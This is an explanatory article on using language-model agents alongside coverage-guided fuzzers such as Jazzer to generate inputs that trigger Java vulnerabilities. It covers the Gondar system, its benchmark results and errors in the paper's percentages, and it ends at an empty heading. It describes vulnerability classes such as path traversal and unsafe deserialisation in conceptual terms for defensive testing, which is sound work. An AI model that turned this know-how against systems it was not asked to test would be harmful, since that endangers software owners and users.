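# Language-model agents and coverage-guided fuzzers: producing inputs that trigger software vulnerabilities

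## Fuzzing, bug detectors and inputs that must carry meaning

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The inputs can be image files, web requests, database queries or anything else the program reads. Most of them are junk, but they take little computing time to make and run. When an input causes a failure, the fuzzing tool, called a fuzzer, saves it so that a developer can reproduce the failure. Since 2016, Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source projects called OSS-Fuzz. By late 2024, Google counted over 11,000 vulnerabilities that the service had reported and helped maintainers fix.

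Fuzzers have trouble triggering some vulnerabilities because these need a valid document of a particular kind with particular content, which random changes to bytes hardly ever produce. Since 2025, several research groups have paired fuzzers with agents, which are language models that work in a loop, using tools such as code search and program execution and seeing the results. Whether the pairing helps depends on what a fuzzer already does well alone and on how one defines success.

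### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer produces bytes, but most code does not take raw bytes directly. A library may have hundreds of functions, each with its own kinds of arguments. So someone first writes a harness, also called a fuzz target, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. In LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the harness is a single function that takes an array of bytes and runs the code under test on them. It must accept any input, including empty, huge or malformed input. It should also be fast and deterministic, because the fuzzer calls it repeatedly in one process.

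A seed is an input that the fuzzer starts from or keeps for mutation, and the corpus is the set of seeds. For a graphics library, the initial corpus might be a few small image files. A fuzzer can start with an empty corpus, but it progresses much more slowly if the code requires structured input.

After that the work is a loop. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describes the version that dominates practice, coverage-guided fuzzing, which goes roughly like this:

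1. The fuzzer picks a seed from the corpus, usually with a preference for seeds whose earlier mutants ran new code.
2. It mutates the seed: it flips some bits, substitutes a byte, inserts or deletes a block.
3. It runs the harness on the result, while extra instructions in the program record which branches execution takes.
4. If the run took a branch that no input in the corpus had taken, the new input joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
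5. If the program crashes or a bug detector fires, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.

A toy program from LLVM shows why step 4 helps. The program crashes when its input starts with three particular characters, which it checks one after another. A fuzzer guessing blindly would be choosing among 256 × 256 × 256 combinations, about 16.8 million. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer keeps an input that gets the first character right, because that input runs slightly more code than the others. It then only has to find the second character, and then the third. In the example's log, the fuzzer adds four inputs to the corpus within the first 1,700 runs.

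Coverage feedback can't guide a fuzzer through a check that compares four bytes with a fixed value in one operation, because an input with every byte wrong takes the same branch as one that is nearly right. Many fuzzers therefore add value feedback, which measures how close a compared value came to matching. Meumertzheim, in *Java Fuzzing with Jazzer [Complete Guide]*, explains that Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, counts every matching bit as progress, much as it would a new branch. Instead of searching through some 4.3 billion values, the fuzzer has to get 32 bits right, a few at a time. LLVM estimates that with value feedback the program may run at half speed and the corpus may grow several times larger.

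Team Atlanta's *Jazzer+LibAFL* describes how a competitor in AIxCC, an automated bug-finding contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, replaced Jazzer's engine. The new engine sometimes failed on simple harnesses because its memory comparisons did not indicate how close two values were.

### Bug detectors and input filters

Step 5 assumes that somebody can recognise a failure. This can be hard in C and C++, where a program that reads past the end of a block of memory may crash, or may read whatever is stored next and continue. Testers therefore build the program with a bug detector, code that reports a violation when something unsafe happens. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) describes one common design, which puts forbidden strips of memory between the program's objects and reports any access to a strip. The check is fast, but it misses an access that skips over the strip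 and lands in another valid object. Still, fuzzing became known for finding memory errors of this sort. Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that led Google to start OSS-Fuzz, was one such error.

The literature calls a bug detector a "sanitizer", which is easy to confuse with "sanitization", the term security engineers use for input filtering. An input filter is a check in the program itself that rejects or cleans dangerous input. It ships with the product and protects its users, whereas a bug detector exists only in the test build and reports bugs. Both can appear in one experiment. Meumertzheim (2022), in *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer*, reports a fuzzing run against JsonSanitizer, an input-filtering library. The run showed that the library let through text that could inject a script into a web page.

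Java changes what a detector has to look for. The Java runtime checks array accesses as the program goes, so the classic C error becomes an ordinary exception. What remains are vulnerabilities in which every single operation is legal Java. Three of them recur in the research on agents:

- In a path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name that leads out of the folder the program meant to serve.
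- In unsafe deserialisation, the program rebuilds objects from stored bytes, and whoever controls the bytes can choose which kinds of object it builds and so which code runs on the way.
- XML, a text format for nested data, lets a document refer to a resource outside itself, an external entity. A parser that follows the reference may read a private file or contact a server on an attacker's behalf.

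None of these cases causes a crash. The program opens the file, creates the object or parses the document, and a fuzzer without a special detector records a normal run. The remedy is a detector that monitors the operation itself. Meumertzheim's guide sketches one for path traversal that hooks into Java's file class, resolves each path to its actual location, and throws an exception if that location is not on an allowlist.

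Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a Java logging library that caused an industry-wide emergency in December 2021, prompted this work. Google (2021) paid Code Intelligence, the company behind Jazzer, $25,000 for its part in the response, which included a detector for the kind of remote lookup involved. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes further detectors, for deserialisation and for injection into directory queries. It also reports that a detector for command execution had caught a serious flaw in a C++ library for 3D models, so such detectors are needed beyond Java.

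Adding bug detectors to fuzzers has proved less effective than Meumertzheim hoped in 2022. Meumertzheim argued that fuzzers already explored code well and lacked only a way to notice a vulnerability when it was triggered. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues report running Jazzer with its detectors for a day on each harness, using fifty processor cores. It set off the detector for only 8 of 54 known vulnerabilities.

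### Reaching a sink and triggering a vulnerability

A small web program that shows photographs might have a function that takes a picture's name from the request, puts the album folder's name in front of it, and opens the file. The line that opens the file is a sink, a place in the code where a security-sensitive operation happens. Other sinks run system commands or query databases.

In a program that serves pictures from an album, a request for an ordinary picture reaches the sink, the line that opens the file, without triggering the vulnerability. To trigger it, a request has to name a file outside the album, and then the detector fires. Both requests can run the same lines of the program, so coverage feedback may not distinguish them. Once the corpus holds one harmless request, the fuzzer then won't keep a second that comes closer to triggering the vulnerability. Jazzer's detectors do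 supply value feedback at many sinks, which helps when the text that arrives there is roughly a copy of some input bytes. If the program has unpacked, decoded or rearranged those bytes on the way, a hint about the text at the sink is hard to turn into a useful change to the input.

The gap also appears outside Java. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, built a benchmark by putting real, previously fixed bugs back into widely used programs such as OpenSSL and the SQLite database. A small check for each bug records separately whether execution reached the faulty code and whether the condition for the fault was met. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three fuzzers on the benchmark's latest version, running them for 24 hours on nine programs. The fuzzers reached 77 of 127 bugs and triggered 43. For the other 34 they reached, no input met the condition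 for the fault.

Magma has a third category, detection, because a fault can occur without the fuzzer noticing. Work on Java vulnerabilities mostly treats detection as part of triggering, so a vulnerability counts as triggered when the bug detector fires. Fleischer and colleagues use "exploited" for the same event. In this research, an exploit input is therefore one that makes a bug detector fire in a test harness, not a working attack on a live system. A working attack would also depend on conditions the harness leaves out, such as whether data from outsiders reaches the tested function in a real installation and what other defences are in place.

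When the tester already knows which sink to target, directed fuzzing steers the fuzzer towards it. *SeedSmith* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which source-code analysis maps which parts of the program can lead to which, and the fuzzer then prefers seeds whose execution came closer to the sink. Programs often decide only while running which function to call next, and where the analysis misses such a call, a reachable sink can appear to be infinitely far away. Even a complete map would only help the fuzzer reach the sink. Once execution gets there, the distance is zero and can't guide the fuzzer towards an input that triggers the bug.

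### Semantic constraints

Vikram distinguishes inputs that are structurally valid from inputs that are semantically meaningful. A structurally valid input obeys the rules of its format, so its brackets close, its lengths add up and its tags nest. A semantic constraint is a condition on what the parts of the input mean in a particular program, which the format's rules do not specify. Fleischer and colleagues mention two kinds of semantic constraint among the vulnerabilities that Jazzer reached but failed to trigger.

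One example is a program that rebuilds its objects from XML. The parser uses each element's name to find the matching class, then converts the element's contents into the types of that class's fields. If a field holds a whole number and the document supplies a word, the conversion fails and the parser stops. An input that triggers the vulnerability must be well-formed XML, use the names of real classes and fields, put the right type of content into each field, and still lead to the unsafe operation. Changing one byte at random will most likely break a tag. Mutations that leave the tags intact tend to end in the same conversion error as thousands before them, so they reach no new branch for the fuzzer to reward. The class definitions contain the information the fuzzer lacks.

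The other is a path that has to get past an input filter. The photograph program, for example, might have a filter that inspects the requested name and rejects or rewrites anything suspicious. A dangerous name must then look acceptable when it enters the filter and still lead outside the album when it comes out. (If the filter is sound, no such name exists and there is no vulnerability to find.) This is hard for a fuzzer because the filter was built to catch the obvious steps towards a dangerous path. When an input moves in that direction, the filter either rejects it before it reaches the sink or makes it harmless. Getting further requires working out from the filter's code what its author overlooked.

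### What an agent adds, and what it lacks

Both cases require reading, which fuzzers do not do. A language model is trained on a great deal of source code and most common file formats. As an agent, it can search a project for the class behind an XML element, read the filter line by line, write a short script that builds a candidate input, run it, and revise the script based on the error message. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a security analyst who starts at the sink and works backwards through the code.

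Agents produce inputs much more slowly than fuzzers. In Meumertzheim's demonstration on the Log4j logging library, Jazzer ran a single harness 2,450 times a second. In the main GPT-5 experiment by Fleischer and colleagues, the agents wrote 518 inputs meant to reach sinks and 3,037 meant to trigger vulnerabilities, across all 22 projects. At the rate in Meumertzheim's demonstration, Jazzer would run them all in about a second and a half. OSS-Fuzz as a whole was already running some 4 trillion tests a week in its first year, according to Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016). An agent is therefore worth the money only if each of its inputs is as useful as a very large number of random ones. If an agent's input is almost right, it is cheaper to have a fuzzer try every small variation than to have the agent reason about it again.

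One earlier use of language models in fuzzing was to write harnesses. In August 2023 Google had a model write new ones for projects in OSS-Fuzz, and after some work on the prompts the projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in code coverage. Google reported that by late 2024 an extended version had added coverage in 272 C and C++ projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), agents produce a Java harness in about ten minutes for $3.20. A harness lets the fuzzer reach code it could not reach before, but it does not help produce the inputs that code needs.

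Researchers have combined slow, code-reading agents with fast fuzzers in three ways to produce inputs. In Gondar, by Fleischer and colleagues, the two run together throughout the test. Agents add inputs to the fuzzer's corpus, and the fuzzer returns inputs that have reached a sink. In SeedSmith, by Zhu and colleagues, the agent first studies the code and writes a set of seeds aimed at one sink, and an unmodified fuzzer takes over from there. In Vikram's Gentoo, the agent reads the code once and writes a generator, a program that quickly produces many valid inputs by making random choices within rules. If the rules are good enough, the fuzzer may not need to mutate inputs or measure coverage at all.

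## Why more computing power does not find these inputs

### Partial credit

Suppose a program ignores every file that does not begin with a particular four-byte marker. A fuzzer that guesses at random has a 1 in 2^32 chance of producing the marker on each try, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At 2,450 runs a second, the speed in Meumertzheim's Log4j demonstration, that takes about 20 days on one processor core, or ten hours on fifty.

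With feedback on each byte, as in LLVM's toy program, the fuzzer needs about 256 tries for the first byte and about 256 more for each of the others. That makes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, which take less than half a second. (This assumes the fuzzer knows which byte to change. If it picks a byte at random in a 100-byte file, it needs a hundred times as many tries, which still take under a minute.)

Each additional byte multiplies the number of tries by 256 without feedback, but adds only 256 tries with it. Fifty cores make either search fifty times faster, which doesn't offset even one more byte of blind guessing. For an eight-byte marker, blind guessing on fifty cores would take nearly five million years, while guessing with feedback would take about 2,048 tries.

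A fuzzer's search depends on telling an almost-right input from a wrong one, and a hash check makes that impossible. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a number of fixed length, and changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the result. If a program hashes a password and compares the result with a stored hash, value feedback may show that one guess's hash matches the stored one in 140 of 256 bits and another's in 120. The first guess is still no closer to the password, and its mutants do no better than fresh guesses. Fleischer and colleagues give an example from AIxCC in the automation server Jenkins, where a request reaches the sink only if one of its headers has the same hash as a certain phrase. A fuzzer would not guess the phrase with any realistic number of cores, but anyone who reads the source code can copy it from there.

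Fields that must agree with each other cause a similar problem, even without cryptography. If a fuzzer inserts a byte into a 100-byte record that contains its own length and a one-byte checksum of its content, the record is invalid until the fuzzer corrects both fields. A random byte change has a 1 in 25,600 chance of correcting the length (100 positions times 256 values) and the same chance of correcting the checksum. Two random changes correct both, in either order, about once in 330 million tries. If the fuzzer could keep a record with one field corrected, it would need fewer than 40,000 tries on average. But it discards such a record because earlier mutants have already taken both of the parser's rejection branches, so the record adds no coverage.

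Value feedback can help with the length, because the program compares it with a plain count. But the feedback covers only one comparison at a time. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its AIxCC system, explains that the fuzzer therefore has difficulty when several distant conditions must hold at once.

### The cost of the next vulnerability

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how more computing power affects bug finding in whole programs. They ran libFuzzer and AFL, another popular fuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four CPU-years in total. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. They estimated that 512 machines would expose in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine exposes in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding each further bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps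 doubling it.

The explanation is that some bugs are much rarer than others. Let p_i be the chance that a random input triggers bug i. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Each term stays near zero until n approaches 1/p_i, and then climbs toward one. Suppose one in 1,000 inputs triggers the most common bug, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 triggers the one after that, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then uncovers about one more bug, and finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many inputs.

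This result rests on several assumptions:

- The extra machines were simulated. Böhme and Falk recorded ordinary runs and divided the time stamps, as if one fuzzer had worked faster. That amounts to assuming that machines share every new seed instantly and at no cost, so real machines would do worse.
- The bugs' rarities must follow a power law, with a few common bugs and a great many rare ones. If only one bug is left, or all are equally rare, the exponential cost disappears.
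- The formula describes a fuzzer whose odds never change. A coverage-guided fuzzer improves its odds as its corpus grows, so for such fuzzers the evidence is the measurements alone.

The measurements fit well, but there is less data on vulnerabilities than on coverage. The vulnerability counts come from the first few minutes of fuzzing 25 programs, each with a known flaw. The coverage data also included an exception. Coverage of libxml2, an XML library, suddenly began to grow faster partway through, so slow growth doesn't always mean that progress has ended.

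The result also holds only if the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whose comments the paper reprints, objected that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. In the formula, more machines raise n, while a better way of producing inputs raises the p_i.

### Jazzer with 33 times the computing power

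Fleischer and colleagues, who belong to Team Atlanta, tested this on their 54 known Java vulnerabilities, using 53 harnesses. The smaller run gave Jazzer three cores for 12 hours per harness. The larger run, mentioned earlier, gave it fifty cores for a day per harness, or 63,600 CPU-hours in total. At cloud prices, the two runs would cost about $98 and $3,264. A third run used a version of Jazzer modified for directed fuzzing.

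| Run | Not reached | Reached only | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores, 12 hours | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores, 24 hours | 25 | 21 | 8 |
| Directed Jazzer, 3 cores, 12 hours | 27 | 15 | 12 |

With 33 times the computing power, Jazzer reached three more sinks but triggered no more vulnerabilities. Even one new vulnerability per doubling of computing power would have yielded about five. Coverage had mostly stopped growing long before the end, with half the targets reaching 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes and 70% within six hours. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* concludes that the gap comes from semantics rather than resources.

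Jazzer never reached 25 of the vulnerabilities. Fleischer and colleagues examined the 21 of these that Gondar later triggered. Seventeen needed input in a complex format, such as an archive, an XML document or a compiled Java class. Two needed several interactions in the right order, and two lacked instrumentation.

Jazzer reached 21 vulnerabilities without triggering them. The paper attributes 18 of these failures to complex conditions, such as the typed XML documents and filtered paths described earlier. In two more, the detector's condition required a longer input sequence than value feedback could guide the fuzzer through. In the last, the sink used a function that value feedback did not cover. Only this last failure has an obvious fix that requires no reasoning about the program, which is to instrument the function.

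*ATLANTIS* reports an earlier run by the same team, in which Jazzer was tested on 42 vulnerabilities for eight hours with over 100 cores per harness. Jazzer triggered 15 of them, reached another 16 without triggering them, and missed 11. It triggered 36% of this set, against 15% of the later one, so the shares depend on which vulnerabilities are in the benchmark. The reasons Jazzer failed to trigger vulnerabilities it had reached also differed. Complex conditions accounted for nine of the 16. In four others, the fuzzer had produced so many inputs that reached the sink that it failed to concentrate on the useful ones.

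### Steering the fuzzer

That last problem suggests that Jazzer may have had enough computing power but used it on the wrong parts of the code. The directed run tests this under favorable conditions, because Fleischer and colleagues entered the location of every vulnerable sink by hand, which a tester looking for unknown vulnerabilities could not do.

Directed Jazzer reached only one more sink than plain Jazzer on the same budget, but it triggered four more vulnerabilities. Steering therefore helped more than multiplying the computing power by 33. This is probably because a directed fuzzer more often mutates seeds that have already reached the sink, though with numbers this small some of the difference could be luck. Directed Jazzer still failed to trigger 42 of the 54 vulnerabilities. Calls that the source-code analysis missed may have made some sinks hard to steer towards, but they can't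 explain why it reached 15 sinks without triggering the vulnerability.

### What the run leaves open

These figures come from one Java fuzzer, Jazzer, on a benchmark assembled by the people who built a rival system. Their system was designed for vulnerabilities that need structured input, so they had good reason to include such vulnerabilities. The figures therefore don't show what share of undiscovered Java vulnerabilities Jazzer can't trigger, or whether a different Java fuzzer would also have triggered only eight. In the Magma tests on C programs, fuzzers triggered 43 of the 77 bugs they reached, while Jazzer triggered 8 of 29 in the large Java run.

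The starting seeds also matter. Fleischer and colleagues used the OSS-Fuzz corpus where one existed and otherwise started with no seeds. A fuzzer with no sample archive has to discover the archive format by mutation, the kind of task it does worst. A tester with a folder of sample files would probably have reached more sinks with almost no extra effort.

The comparison between the two Jazzer runs is more robust than the totals. Both runs used the same vulnerabilities, so a biased selection can't by itself explain why so much more computing power changed so little. The selection does limit how far the finding extends to other kinds of bugs.

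### Grammars and constraint solvers

A fuzzer can also get knowledge of its input from a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs of a given format, instead of from a language model. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a fuzzer called Superion that parses each seed into a tree and replaces, inserts or deletes whole branches. The mutated inputs still obey the grammar, so many more of them get past the target program's parser.

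A grammar can also produce inputs from scratch. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fastest such tools make millions of valid inputs per second. But ordinary grammars can't express agreement between distant parts of an input. For example, the usual grammar for CSV files, which store tables as plain text, allows rows with different numbers of columns. A grammar alone also can't compute a checksum.

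Some newer tools therefore let a tester add constraints to the grammar. One, FANDANGO, generates a set of inputs, scores them against the constraints, and mutates and recombines them until some pass. When given the rule that all rows of a CSV file must have equal length, it produced only files with a single row or a single column, which satisfy the rule trivially. When Crump and colleagues required exactly three rows and three columns, it took over ten seconds per valid file. Their faster version of FANDANGO produces 877 valid test programs a minute for a subset of C, while the original produced none.

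Better inputs of this kind get further into a program. In *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025), inputs generated from a grammar with constraints covered 80.3% of the statements in a file-transfer server in 13.5 minutes. AFLNET, a mutation-based fuzzer for network protocols, covered 69.6% and took over a hundred times as long. Part of the difference arose because AFLNET handles only one communication channel per run, while the protocol uses more than one. The experiment measured coverage, which is weak evidence of the ability to trigger a vulnerability.

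The main drawback is that somebody has to write the rules. *ELFuzz* (2025) compares a language-model system with older tools, including one that infers constraints automatically. On five of six programs, the inferred constraints added nothing to what the grammar achieved alone. Knowledge about a particular program is even harder to supply this way. An XML grammar does not list the classes that a particular Java application will build from a document, so a tester would have to read the application's code and add them.

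A good grammar for archives or XML might be enough to reach many of the sinks that Jazzer never reached. Fleischer and colleagues did not include a grammar-based fuzzer in their comparison, so we don't know how many of the 54 it would have reached or triggered.

Constraint solvers compute inputs from conditions in the program itself. In concolic execution, a tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records each condition it reaches as a constraint on the input bytes. A solver then computes a new input that changes the outcome of one condition. Because the solver handles related conditions together, it can change several distant bytes at once, which random mutation rarely achieves.

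Team Atlanta built such a tool for Java. *ATLANTIS* reports that after an hour of ordinary fuzzing on an image library, the tool raised branch coverage by about 9.5%. A solver can also help trigger a vulnerability, in addition to reaching the code that contains it. In a compression library, the tool found an input that passed all the checks before a memory allocation and made the program run out of memory.

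A solver struggles when there are too many equations or they are too hard. A comparison inside a loop adds a new condition on every pass, and in one test more than 5,000 accumulated. The team capped the number recorded at any one place in the code, which lost some information. A solver also can't practically reverse a cryptographic hash, so it would fail on the Jenkins example too.

Team Atlanta's system produced 118 successful triggering inputs in the AIxCC final. A component that combined fuzzing with concolic execution produced 2 of them, while plain fuzzing of C and Java programs with the provided harnesses produced 58.

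## Gondar: agents and a fuzzer exchanging inputs as they run

Gondar, which Fleischer and colleagues built and compared with Jazzer, keeps the fuzzer and adds agents that read the program's source code. It grew out of the Java part of the team's competition entry. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis-Java* describes that earlier version, which ran more than half a dozen tools together, including a directed fuzzer and a constraint solver. Gondar has fewer parts. It first lists sinks, then runs Jazzer alongside two agents, one that tries to reach the sinks and one that tries to trigger vulnerabilities at sinks already reached.

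The two agents match the two ways in which Jazzer failed: it never reached some sinks, and it reached others without triggering the vulnerability.

### Listing the sinks

Running an agent on each sink costs money, and a large Java program can have thousands of sinks. Gondar finds them with CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, which comes with a large database of security-sensitive functions. In the benchmark's 22 projects, this search found 8,262 sinks, of which 54 were vulnerable.

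CodeQL also has rules that flag a sink as potentially dangerous if data from a known outside source, such as a network connection, can flow to it. Gondar ignores these rules because the data in a fuzz test comes from the harness, which CodeQL may not recognise as an outside source. Used on its own, CodeQL flagged only 14 of the 54 vulnerable sinks. SpotBugs, another widely used Java bug-finding tool, flagged 20.

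Gondar shortens the list with its own filters. It drops sinks that only receive fixed values, sinks in test code, and sinks that the harness can't reach according to a map of the program's function calls. These checks removed 7,301 sinks without using a language model. An agent then reads the code around many of the remaining sinks and rules one out only if it finds concrete evidence, such as a check that blocks every dangerous value. With GPT-5 as the model, the final list had 383 sinks, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones.

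About six in seven sinks on that list had no known vulnerability. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose comments appear with the paper, listed this among their concerns. Fleischer and colleagues reply that they chose to keep too many sinks because the agents can't work on a vulnerable sink that the filter has dropped. The extra sinks cause no false alarms, since Gondar reports a vulnerability only when an input triggers the bug detector.

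The extra sinks do make Gondar more expensive to run. CXF, a framework for web services, had 29 sinks on the GPT-5 list, and only one was vulnerable. Running the agent that tries to reach sinks cost $222 on this project. Once Gondar had inputs that reached the vulnerable sink, triggering the vulnerability took four more inputs and cost ten cents.

### The agent that reaches sinks

The first agent, which the paper calls the exploration agent, receives one chain of function calls from the harness to each sink. Gondar prefers short chains because fewer functions usually mean fewer conditions to satisfy. The agent reads the functions along the chain and works out what input format and values they require. In the Jenkins example, the chain includes the function that checks the hash, so the agent finds the required phrase in the code it reads.

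The agent writes a short script that builds the input, rather than writing the bytes directly. A script suits complicated formats and is easier to correct after a failed attempt. A debugger then runs the program on the input and checks whether execution reaches the sink. If it doesn't, the agent learns the last function on the chain that execution reached. Like a fuzzer's coverage feedback, this shows partial progress, but the agent can also read the function where execution took the wrong path and find out what it required.

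Fleischer and colleagues classified by hand how Gondar's agent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled 88 call chains. The agent solved 53. For 30 of these, it found what it needed in the code, where it was usually easy to find. For the other 23, it relied on general knowledge, mostly of common file formats.

### The agent that triggers vulnerabilities

The second agent, called the exploitation agent in the paper, starts from an input that has already reached a sink. A modified version of Jazzer watches the listed sinks and, whenever an input reaches one, saves the input, the function calls that led there, and the type of weakness to look for. The agent reads the code along that path and writes a script that builds an input meant to trigger the bug detector. If the detector isn't triggered, the agent reads the log of the run and revises the script.

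A working example makes the agent's task much smaller, because the agent can study one route that execution took, with real data, instead of reasoning about every route the program might take. When inputs have reached the same sink by several routes, Gondar spreads the attempts among them, since some routes impose harder conditions than others.

After the agent's attempts, Jazzer spends a short time mutating the inputs the agent wrote. For this stage, Gondar keeps value feedback but switches off coverage feedback, because running new code is no longer the goal.

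### What the fuzzer and the agents exchange

Every input that either agent writes goes into Jazzer's corpus, including the ones that fail. For example, a valid archive that contains the wrong file name triggers nothing, but it is a far better seed than random mutation is likely to produce. Jazzer in turn gives the second agent inputs that reach sinks, whether they came from an agent or from mutation.

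In the GPT-5 run, the agents benefited from the fuzzer's inputs and the fuzzer from the agents'. The whole system reached 42 vulnerable sinks, 33 of them with the first agent's own inputs. In Jackson, a library for the JSON data format, that agent spent $206 on 49 inputs, none of which reached the vulnerable sink. Some of Jazzer's inputs did, and the second agent used them to trigger the vulnerability. In Batik, a graphics library, the first agent had no call chain to work from and wrote no inputs, but Jazzer reached the sink. The second agent then wrote 209 inputs without triggering the vulnerability, and the short fuzzing stage that followed triggered it.

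Team Atlanta describes a similar case in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A ZIP archive stores a name for each file inside it. If a program trusts those names when it unpacks the archive, it can write a file outside the intended folder, a form of path traversal. The agent recognised this pattern and built archives with the right structure, but they still needed small changes to trigger the detector. Jazzer used them as seeds, and its mutations eventually produced one that worked.

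### The benchmark

The team found no existing benchmark for this kind of test, so five security researchers built one in 15 person-weeks. It contains 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects and covers 12 types of weakness, including path traversal, unsafe deserialisation, external entities in XML, and command injection. Nineteen come from CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 20 come from AIxCC challenges. The researchers injected the other 15, modelling them on real vulnerabilities. The benchmark records each vulnerability's location and an input that triggers it, so a suitable harness is known to exist.

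AIxCC's organisers plant vulnerabilities in real software, so as many as 35 of the 54 may be artificial. Two projects also account for 24 of the cases, with 14 from Jenkins and ten from Tika, a library that extracts text from documents. A system that does well on these two projects will score well overall.

Gondar also has to be told which type of weakness to look for. It found only one candidate sink in GeoNetwork, a catalogue for map data with about a million lines of code, which suggests the search covered only the type of weakness already known to be in each project. A tester looking for unknown vulnerabilities would have to search for all 12 types, which would lengthen the list of sinks and raise the cost.

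### 41 vulnerabilities against 8

Gondar had the same fuzzing budget as Jazzer's smaller run, but its models cost extra. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, Gondar reached 46 vulnerabilities and triggered 41, while Jazzer reached 26 and triggered 8.

The paper calls this a "4×" improvement, and Team Atlanta calls it "over 5x". The increase of 33 is about four times Jazzer's 8, and Gondar's total of 41 is about five times 8.

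Gondar triggered 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had reached but not triggered in its fifty-core run. Ten of the 14 required input in a strict format, which was an archive format in seven cases. One needed several interactions in the right order, and one depended on a hash. For the other two, the bug detector had given Jazzer no useful feedback. Gondar did not trigger 11 of the 54 vulnerabilities with any of the models tried, so pooling the results of all the models would raise the total only from 41 to 43.

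Fuzzers and language models both make random choices, and Fleischer and colleagues do not mention repeating any run. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain Gondar's lead over Jazzer. Gondar triggered at least 26 vulnerabilities with each of seven models, while Jazzer triggered eight in both of its runs. The smaller differences among the three flagship models, which triggered between 37 and 41, could be due to chance.

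The reviewers also objected that the paper compares Gondar with too few other systems. They named several academic tools that use language models to analyse code, and PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language. Fleischer and colleagues answer that these tools address complementary problems, and they leave the comparison to future work. This answer is reasonable for tools that flag suspicious code without producing an input, but weaker for fuzzers, because a better conventional fuzzer might have triggered more than eight vulnerabilities.

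### Removing one agent at a time

Fleischer and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by running the GPT-5 version of Gondar with one agent switched off at a time. The full system reached 42 vulnerabilities and triggered 37. It reached 29 without the agent that reaches sinks, and triggered 18 without the agent that triggers vulnerabilities.

Those 18 are still more than double the eight vulnerabilities that Jazzer triggered alone, because the agent that only tried to reach sinks gave Jazzer better seeds to mutate. Without this agent, Gondar reached 29 sinks, only three more than Jazzer's 26, so nearly all of the improvement in reaching sinks depends on it.

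The results for path traversal help explain why Gondar needs both agents. The full system reached ten of these vulnerabilities and triggered eight. Without the triggering agent, it triggered two. Many of the others require a valid ZIP file or compiled Java class, and Jazzer's mutations often broke the format of an input that had reached the sink, so the mutated input no longer reached it. Without the reaching agent, Gondar reached only five path traversals but triggered all five. The ones it could no longer reach were also ones that Jazzer's mutations had failed to trigger when the triggering agent was removed.

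Switching off an agent also removes its budget. The reaching agent accounted for $1,369 of the $2,331 that the full system spent on GPT-5. We can't tell from the experiment how the remaining agent would have done with that money. It probably wouldn't have helped the triggering agent much, because that agent can't start until an input has reached the sink.

### How much the fuzzer adds

Fleischer and colleagues separately counted the vulnerabilities that only the combination found. They took the 37 vulnerabilities from the full GPT-5 run and removed those that Jazzer had triggered when run alone or that an agent's own input had triggered, which left seven. The paper's first version gave seven in the text but nine in the highlighted summary below it. The revised version gives seven in both places.

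The comparison can undercount or overcount the vulnerabilities that require cooperation. The agents' results come from the full run, in which Jazzer supplied the triggering agent's starting inputs, so some of the vulnerabilities credited to the agents alone may also have depended on the fuzzer. Each setup also apparently ran only once. If Jazzer triggers a certain vulnerability in half of its runs, a single run has an even chance of missing it and making cooperation look necessary. Some of the seven might drop off the list if the team repeated the runs.

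The first version of the paper also states that the short fuzzing stage succeeded in 38% to 77% of the cases where the agent had failed, but the paper's table contradicts this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the agent succeeded by itself in 35 attempts, fuzzing completed another 22, and 44 failed altogether. Fuzzing therefore succeeded in 22 of the 66 attempts where the agent had failed, or 33%.

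The published range appears to measure the share of successful attempts that fuzzing completed, rather than how often fuzzing succeeded after the agent failed. Fuzzing completed 22 of the 57 successful attempts (39%), and the same calculation for the other models gives figures up to 77%. Of the attempts where the agent failed, fuzzing succeeded in 3% to 46%, depending on the model. Counting each sink once is fairer, because some sinks received many more attempts than others. By that count, fuzzing succeeded at 17% to 43% of the sinks where the agent had failed, and the revised paper gives this range.

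The paper seems to make a similar mistake when it says that 10% to 43% of attempts succeed with the first input. These figures match the table only as shares of the successful attempts. As shares of all attempts, they are 3% to 22%. The lower figures strengthen the paper's conclusion that agents need to run their inputs and revise them.

Fuzzing after a failed attempt is still worthwhile because it is cheap. In the GPT-5 run, three-core fuzzing for the entire benchmark cost $98, about 4% of the total.

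### Cost, and a much simpler agent

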